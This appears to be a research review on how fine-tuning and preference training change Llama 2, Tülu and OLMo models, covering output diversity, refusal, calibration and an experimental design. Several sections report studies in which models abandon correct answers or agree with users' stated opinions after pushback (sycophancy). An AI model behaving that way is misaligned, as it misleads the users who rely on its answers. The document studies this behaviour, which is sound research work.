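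Juzek and Ward treat low entropy in the table as a lack of surprise, and suggest that fine-tuning and RLHF may have led chat models to overuse "delve". But entropy measures how widely a model spreads its predictions, not whether the next word matches them. A model that confidently predicts the wrong word has low entropy but high surprise. A direct test would compare the probabilities that the base and chat models give to "delve" and its alternatives in the same sentences. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that some other feature of ChatGPT's abstracts could explain the result, and they don't try to separate the effects of fine-tuning and RLHF.

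### Could style alone narrow the answers?

Yang and colleagues suggest that chat training works largely by making the model more likely to start with stock openings such as "Sure". On this view, the base model becomes predictable after such words even without that training.

They tested the idea on Llama 3, not Llama 2. The 70B base model wrote the answer, but whenever its top choice for the next word had a low probability, the 8B chat model supplied the word instead. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly afterwards. On multiple-choice questions it fell more slowly, but still considerably. A few words from a chat model were therefore enough to make a base model much more predictable without changing its weights.

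The test doesn't quite show that the style of those words was responsible. The chat model supplied words where the base model was most uncertain, which is where its answers would have branched. Settling those choices would remove variety even if the added words had no particular style. Some of the words may also have carried content, such as the first word of a story. Inserting random tokens didn't have the same effect, but random tokens are an extreme comparison. A better control would use the base model's own most likely word at each of those points and compare how far the branching factor fell.

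A standard format can even lower the branching factor without removing a single possible answer. Suppose that a base model replies to a question with one token, chosen evenly from four options. Its branching factor is 4. A chat model writes nine fixed tokens of polite introduction and then chooses evenly from the same four options. All its uncertainty is in the last of ten tokens, so its branching factor is

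$$\exp\Big(\frac{\log 4}{10}\Big) = 4^{0.1} = 1.15$$

Both models have four equally likely answers, but one appears to vary very little. Llama 2-Chat does tend to write longer answers, as in the coffee machine reviews, and stock openings would make the gap especially large in the first few tokens. Self-BLEU has a similar weakness, because a shared introduction raises the overlap between answers that then say different things. Counting distinct meanings is the best protection against this problem.

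The format of the base model's output also widens the gap. Lin and colleagues note that an untuned model may repeat the question, invent further questions or add background instead of answering, and all of these count as variety. Part of the base model's branching factor of 12 at the start of an answer may reflect uncertainty about what kind of text comes next, which doesn't help someone who wants different answers.

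Worked examples in the prompt reduce this uncertainty. Lin and colleagues found that a system prompt and three carefully styled examples could bring a strong base model close to its chat version in answer quality. They scored qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, but not variety. Running the Llama 2 base models with the same three examples and counting the distinct meanings would show how much diversity remains when both models' outputs are at least attempts to answer. The multiple-choice results from Yang and colleagues give a partial answer, because chat training still had the largest effect even though some of the prompts contained worked examples.

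Repeated safety phrasing probably explains less. If a chat model refuses five times out of ten, those five answers add only one meaning to the count, and Lin and colleagues found that safety words were among those that had changed most. This could matter a great deal on a test full of sensitive prompts, but it can hardly explain the results for Grace Hopper, a startup CEO or a coffee machine, where the model had nothing to refuse.

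### Which stage narrows the model most?

The pattern of changed tokens doesn't require preference training. Lin and colleagues repeated their test on Vicuna 7B, which has the same Llama 2 base but only supervised fine-tuning, and on Mistral's supervised 7B model. In both of these pairs, as in Llama 2 base and chat, fewer than a tenth of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three choices, and the words that changed most often were similar. However, Vicuna may have learned some of these word choices from a chatbot trained with RLHF.

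Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor at each training stage in model families with published checkpoints. All the results in the table come from a story-writing task.

| Models | Fall after SFT | Further fall after preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow models | 42% (4.05 to 2.35) | 8% (2.35 to 2.17, with either DPO or PPO) |

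Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in two of the three families. The branching factor can't fall below 1, so the later stage has less left to remove, but the RLHFlow model's, at 2.35, could still have fallen a long way. A version of DPO that collected new answers from the model as it trained kept more variety than standard DPO. The two sizes of OLMo 2 gave opposite results, and the dataset had only 11 story plots, so it would be rash to assume these proportions apply to Llama 2.

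None of these models had Meta's type of rejection sampling. Training on the best of $K$ answers narrows a model, but some arithmetic suggests that it can't easily produce drops in the branching factor as large as these. Let $\pi$ be the model before selection and $\pi_K$ the distribution of the selected answers. The fall in the entropy of a whole answer is

$$H(\pi) - H(\pi_K) = D_{KL}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log \pi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[-\log \pi(y)]\Big)$$

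The term in brackets is zero if the winning answers are, on average, no more predictable than the rest. The total fall then equals the KL divergence, which is at most 1.40 nats for the best of 10. Halving the branching factor over a 100-token answer requires a fall of $100 \log 2 = 69$ nats. Even three perfect rounds of selection, which could produce a fall of at most 5.91 nats, would lower the branching factor by only about 6%.

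Rejection sampling could reduce variety more if the reward model gave higher scores to predictable answers, such as those full of stock phrases, because the term in brackets would then be large. Training several times on a limited set of winners could also sharpen the model more than the formula allows. Still, given these numbers, selection alone is unlikely to have caused the large gap in token entropy between the Llama 2 base and chat models. PPO isn't bound by the formula's limit, and Meta's drift penalty was weak.

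Rejection sampling is a better explanation for the loss of different meanings, such as the identical customers, than for the low entropy. Turning an even split between two kinds of answer into near certainty takes only about 0.69 nats, which is too little to notice in the branching factor of a long text. If the reward model gave slightly higher scores to reviews with customers in their early thirties, repeated selection could have removed almost all other customers without making the wording of each review less varied.

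Comparisons of sampled answers also suggest that RLHF contributes to the loss of diversity. In Meta's test, the RLHF versions gave less varied factual answers than the supervised model. Kirk and colleagues, in a study of RLHF first posted in 2023, compared sampled answers using Self-BLEU, distinct word sequences and embeddings. Yang and colleagues cite that study as independent evidence that diversity across samples falls. Preference optimization can remove some kinds of variety even where supervised fine-tuning has changed the token probabilities more.

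### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

Touvron and colleagues describe part of the narrowing as an improvement, because a supervised model learns to imitate its worst annotators as well as its best, and RLHF gradually removes the worst answers. Removing them lowers measured diversity, though few users would want them. Diversity scores don't measure quality, so even a model that produces nonsense can score very well.

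Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between diversity and quality for the Llama 3 8B pair in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They sampled 10 answers to each open-ended prompt in a set taken from real conversations, counted the distinct meanings, and scored quality with a separate reward model.

| | Distinct meanings in 10 answers | Average reward |
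|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 2.58 | 7.62 |

They summarize this as a base model that is 3.15 times more diverse and a chat model with 5.95 times higher quality. The diversity ratio is meaningful because it compares two counts, but the quality ratio isn't, because the usual training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave those differences unchanged but shrink the ratio from 5.95 to 1.56. The reward model clearly gives higher scores to the chat model's answers, but a reward model trained on people's preferences may also reward the style of chat models regardless of quality.

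The two averages don't measure how many of the base model's eight meanings were usable. If only three were, and all of the chat model's were, then both models gave a user about the same number of usable meanings to choose from. Researchers could settle this for the Llama 2 pairs, whose weights are released, by counting only the distinct answers that meet some standard of quality.

Variety can also lower accuracy on questions with one right answer. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions with cautious and with loose sampling settings. The looser settings cut the base model's accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5%, but the chat model's only from 78.5% to 75.9%, because there were fewer unlikely tokens to sample from the chat model.

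At least some of the base model's extra variety seems useful. Wang and colleagues generated answers by switching between the base and chat models from word to word. In one version, the base model chooses the next word when its prediction is uncertain, since several continuations are then plausible, and the chat model supplies function words such as "and" and "if" to keep the text coherent. Their best version improved the combination of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needed no retraining, and human judges supported the result. If the base model had contributed only bad answers, mixing in its words should have lowered quality as much as raising the chat model's temperature.

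## Comparisons that separate the training stages

Some developers release a model after each stage of training, so researchers can test the stages one at a time. The family closest to Llama 2 is Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which starts from the same base models.

### Tülu 2 adds a checkpoint between base and chat

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the Llama 2 base models at 7B, 13B and 70B on 326,154 examples. They then trained each fine-tuned model further with DPO and released the models from both stages. With Meta's base weights, this gives three checkpoints at each size.

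Comparing the base and SFT models measures the effect of imitating these particular examples. Comparing the SFT and DPO models measures the effect of DPO with one particular set of preference data, on a model already trained on those examples. Neither comparison separates the effect of the method from that of the data, and the data can matter a great deal. When Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on an older mixture of examples, 39.9% of its ToxiGen outputs were toxic, compared with 7.0% when they used the new mixture.

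The table sets their results beside the scores that Meta reported for its own models.

| Size | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, Tülu 2 SFT | TruthfulQA, Llama 2-Chat | ToxiGen, Tülu 2 SFT | ToxiGen, Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3% | 50.2% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| 13B | 41.9% | 55.8% | 62.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 70B | 50.2% | 62.2% | 64.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

At 70B, Tülu 2's supervised training alone raised the TruthfulQA score by 12.0 points, and Meta's whole process raised it by 14.0. At 7B, the gains were 16.9 and 23.8 points. So supervised training can produce most of the improvement that Meta reported, starting from the same base models. That doesn't prove that it produced most of the improvement in Llama 2-Chat, and the two teams ran the test separately, so differences in prompting or grading may account for a few points. Ivison and colleagues left out TruthfulQA scores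 for Tülu 2's DPO stage because the prompts in UltraFeedback, its preference dataset, include TruthfulQA questions.

On ToxiGen, supervised training left enough toxic output for DPO to remove at 7B, but almost none at 70B.

DPO also raised the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, from 73.9% to 85.1%. The model's answers grew about 15% longer, and its MMLU score barely changed. But on TydiQA, which has questions in many languages, the 70B model's score fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the preference data were mostly in English rather than because of the preferences themselves.

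Tülu 2 is a poor stand-in for Llama 2-Chat. About two thirds of its supervised examples came from people's conversations with ChatGPT or from other text written by OpenAI's models, whereas people wrote Meta's examples. Tülu 2 then had one stage of DPO, using GPT-4's preference ratings from UltraFeedback, instead of repeated rejection sampling and PPO. Its list of data sources includes no safety dataset, and its smaller models didn't learn from the 70B model's answers, as Meta's did. The Tülu 2 family shows what SFT and DPO can do to a Llama 2 base model, but not what each of Meta's stages contributed.

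### Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

The same institute has since released several more model families with a checkpoint after each stage. Most end with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for example by comparing the final number in its answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

| Family | Base model | Sizes with SFT and DPO checkpoints | Final stage |
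|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | RLVR |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | The institute's own | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | RLVR |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | The institute's own | 7B, 32B | RLVR |

*Tulu 3* (2024) also lists a released reward model and the training data for each stage. OLMo 2 reuses the Tülu 3 recipe on a different base. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the model's preference data include answers sampled from development versions of the OLMo 2 supervised models. With *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute released the whole "model flow", its term for the data, code and checkpoints from pretraining onwards.

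Checkpoint names can leave out a training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the OLMo 3 7B sequence as base, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and Instruct. But the developers started Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, a supervised model they had trained to write out its reasoning, and not from the base model. The step from base to Instruct-SFT therefore includes two rounds of supervised training on different data.

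Even in the correct order, comparisons between training stages don't show the effect of the objective alone, because each stage also brings new data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B failed a test of recalling information from its prompt 194 times in 400 as a base model, 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the end of training. It calls these contrasts observational because they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

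### Diversity in OLMo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7B parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the average diversity left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

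| Route | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

On the Think route, nearly all the loss of variety came at the supervised stage. The developers had trained that model on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think using so few source models explains the drop. On the Instruct route, DPO reduced variety by 23 points. DPO looks harmless on the Think route partly because that model had little variety left to lose.

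The Instruct route started from the Think-SFT model, which had a diversity of 38, and its supervised stage raised that to 62. The data for that stage came from more sources. Supervised fine-tuning can apparently restore some diversity as well as remove it, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining an already narrowed model may have different effects from training a base model.

Six other models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average but were much less accurate, solving 50–61% of school maths problems compared with 93% for the final Think model.

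For six tasks with checkable answers, the loss of variety was also measured among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on maths, and less than 10% on one coding test, so most of the variety lost on the coding test was among incorrect answers.

### Two studies of sycophancy, two answers

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B to the preference stage. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 different ways. The supervised model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR.

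Blank and colleagues then changed the preference data. Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were labeled without a judge. In these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answers would be better. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

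Fine-tuning the supervised model on the preferred answers alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO, which also uses the rejected answers. Learning from the contrast between two answers therefore increased sycophancy more than imitating the better one did. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of released checkpoints can give.

Only 11 of the conversations in the pairs have a user making a factual correction, and in none of those does the model give up a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues tested the models directly, the large one was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and DPO seems to have passed on that difference through answers about other things. The result provides a lot of evidence about preference optimization as an algorithm but little about whether people prefer flattery, since no person chose between these answers.

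In Tülu 3, DPO slightly lowered the sycophancy rate. But when Blank and colleagues retrained the Tülu 3 supervised model on pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It reports three tests on the checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face. The first counts the correct answers that the model gives up under increasingly forceful rebuttals, the second measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and the third measures flattery and evasion in personal advice. Here are the scores for OLMo 3 7B.

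| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three families, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning account for most of a model's score. They stress that every supervised model scored at least 92% as high as its preference-trained successor.

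That ratio can understate the later stage's effect. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but DPO added 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, more than a third. In OLMo 3, the largest rise on this test came from RLVR, which rewards correct answers and would not obviously encourage agreement.

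The two studies disagree most about how OLMo 3 responds to being challenged. Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a rise of 3.3 points. The difficulty of the tests probably explains much of this difference. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to made-up authority and citations, and the supervised model already gave in to them most of the time. Blank and colleagues used easier questions and simpler objections, which left more room for a rise. On Tülu 3, both studies found that DPO made the model slightly harder to talk out of a correct answer, which Yao and colleagues also found.

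In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) recorded which moral questions each model gave in on when a user disagreed. Predicting Tülu 3 8B's pattern from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting it from a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%. Two chat models with a common base can be equally sycophantic on average and still give in on different questions, which is another reason not to treat Tülu 2 as a copy of Llama 2-Chat.

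### Refusal and calibration

The effect of a training stage can depend on properties of the previous checkpoint that its scores don't measure. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a base model that differed in the last portion of their pretraining data. All six refused harmful requests at similar rates after the same supervised fine-tuning, but they diverged after the same DPO recipe. A statistic that compares the differences between versions with the differences between repeated runs rose from 3.3 to 16.4. The version whose last pretraining data emphasized safety refused most consistently. A researcher who had only one of these versions would have reported its change as the effect of DPO on refusal, without seeing that the effect varied between versions.

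There is less evidence on calibration. Xiao and colleagues measured the OLMo 2 7B model after DPO, but compared it only with repaired versions of itself. Yao and colleagues compared training stages by measuring how far each model's top answer led its second. The lead grew at every stage in OLMo 2, while in Tülu 3 it grew through SFT and DPO and then stopped growing. The released models they tested typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. This suggests that both SFT and DPO contribute to overconfidence, though Yao and colleagues point out that they measured firmness, not calibration.

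*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data. The supervised model had an AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of only 0.034. AUROC was 0.809 after reinforcement learning and 0.785 after DPO. But all three runs started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already had reinforcement learning. The results therefore show how the methods affect a finished chat model, and perhaps that supervised training can repair one, but not what each method does to a base model's calibration.

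### Other chatbots in the training data

Most of these model families were trained partly on text from chatbots that had already gone through preference training. If ChatGPT learned from human feedback to flatter people, a model that imitates its answers can pick up the habit during supervised fine-tuning. In a stage-by-stage comparison, the flattery would then seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, even though preference training first produced it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't detect this.

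Borrowed habits are sometimes obvious. The OLMo 2 developers removed some synthetic examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff because they had noticed a link between such examples and answers beginning "As an AI language model". Less obvious habits, such as a cheerful tone or frequent use of certain plots, are harder to filter out.

Preference labels have a similar problem. GPT-4 rated the answers for Tülu 2, and AI judges chose the pairs for Tülu 3, so DPO moved these models towards answers that AI models rate highly. Those ratings may match human preferences closely on some questions and poorly on others. AI labels are cheap and consistent, but a result that depends on them shouldn't be described as an effect of human preferences.

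Base models may also have been trained on instructions and answers, which developers now often include in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model changed its verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, before any supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Comparing the released base model with a later checkpoint therefore misses this increase.

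### Does Llama 2's age help?

Ordinary web text collected after about late 2023 contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so a base model trained on it will imitate a chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. If RLHF had made ChatGPT sycophantic, the new base model would start out sycophantic too, and its own preference training might add nothing. Finding no difference between the base and chat models therefore wouldn't rule out RLHF as the cause of the sycophancy.

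Llama 2's pretraining data end in September 2022, which gives its base models an advantage in studies of where a behaviour first came from.

The evidence suggests the advantage is limited, though. Anthropic found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2022, and the first LLaMA model refused about half of a set of harmful requests before ChatGPT could have influenced it, so base models can evidently learn some of these behaviours from people. Exposure to chat-like text doesn't always produce them either. The Swiss model Apertus 8B had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, but its score on Huang and Cai's measure stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. The jump in OLMo 3 also came from data its developers chose deliberately, so it isn't direct evidence about stray web pages.

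Researchers can search OLMo 3's pretraining data for chatbot text, but Meta didn't release Llama 2's, so they have to rely on the model's age to judge whether its data contains any. The advantage of an older base model disappears in supervised training if the examples come from ChatGPT, as most of Tülu 2's did. The base model's age matters less for a question about the preference stage alone, because that comparison starts from the supervised model. The best use of Llama 2's base models would be to train them again on examples written by people.

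### A design for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether preference optimization lowers output diversity. A suitable experiment needs four models at 7B:

- $B$, the Llama 2 base model
- $S$, which is $B$ after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples
- $C$, which is $S$ after further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone
- $P$, which is $S$ after DPO on the same preferred answers and their rejected partners

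To collect the pairs, the researcher samples two answers to each prompt from $S$ and asks people to choose one. Sampling both answers from $S$ keeps other chatbots' styles out of the experiment. It also makes the control $C$ a small version of Meta's rejection sampling, with $K = 2$ and a person in place of the reward model.

Safety data need particular care because refusals tend to sound alike. If some rejected answers were unsafe, DPO would provide a training signal about refusal that $C$ never received. The simplest solution is to include one fixed set of safety examples in the training of $S$, leave safety prompts out of the preference pairs, and test diversity only on harmless requests.

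The prompt format must also stay fixed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a study of OLMo 2's diversity, gave the base model raw text and the later models their chat templates, so the difference between the base model and the first later model includes the change of format. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both formats and found that the template neither created nor removed sycophancy. Diversity may be more sensitive to format, since Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that chat templates themselves reduce it. All four models here should therefore get the same plain text with a few worked examples. The three trained models can then repeat the test in chat format.

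For each prompt, the researcher samples 16 answers and counts the distinct meanings among those that meet a set quality standard. The results might look like this invented example.

| Model | Acceptable meanings in 16 answers |
|---|---|
| $B$ | 6.0 |
| $S$ | 5.2 |
| $C$ | 4.9 |
| $P$ | 3.8 |

Writing $D$ for the count, the preference stage's effect splits into two parts:

$$D_P - D_S = \underbrace{(D_C - D_S)}_{-0.3} + \underbrace{(D_P - D_C)}_{-1.1} = -1.4$$

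The difference between $B$ and $S$ is the effect of the supervised examples. The $-0.3$ comes from more training on preferred answers, and the $-1.1$ comes from also learning which answers to avoid. If $C$ had fallen as far as $P$, imitation alone could explain the loss. But DPO may simply have changed the model more than the control did, so the researcher should save several checkpoints from each run and compare $C$ and $P$ where their answers are equally good.

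Researchers should repeat each training run with a different random seed. If three repeats give $-0.9$, $-1.1$ and $-1.3$ for the difference between $P$ and $C$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $-1.6$ to $-0.6$. With only the first and last of those results, it would run from about $-3.6$ to $+1.4$, so the sign of the difference would be uncertain.

Three repeats mean nine training runs. Ivison and colleagues needed about seven days on a 512-core TPU machine for DPO at 70B. If training time is proportional to model size, a similar run at 7B would take about 17 hours on that machine, and three would take about 50. The supervised runs would add to that. Human judgments may cost more than the computing, since 20,000 comparisons at two minutes each would take 667 hours. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat only requires downloading both models and sampling from them.

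To save compute, the researcher could download the three Tülu 2 checkpoints in place of $B$, $S$ and $P$, and train only $C$, by fine-tuning the released supervised model on UltraFeedback's preferred answers. The checkpoints come in three sizes and take little more work to test than Meta's pair, but using them brings ChatGPT's text and GPT-4's ratings back into the training data.
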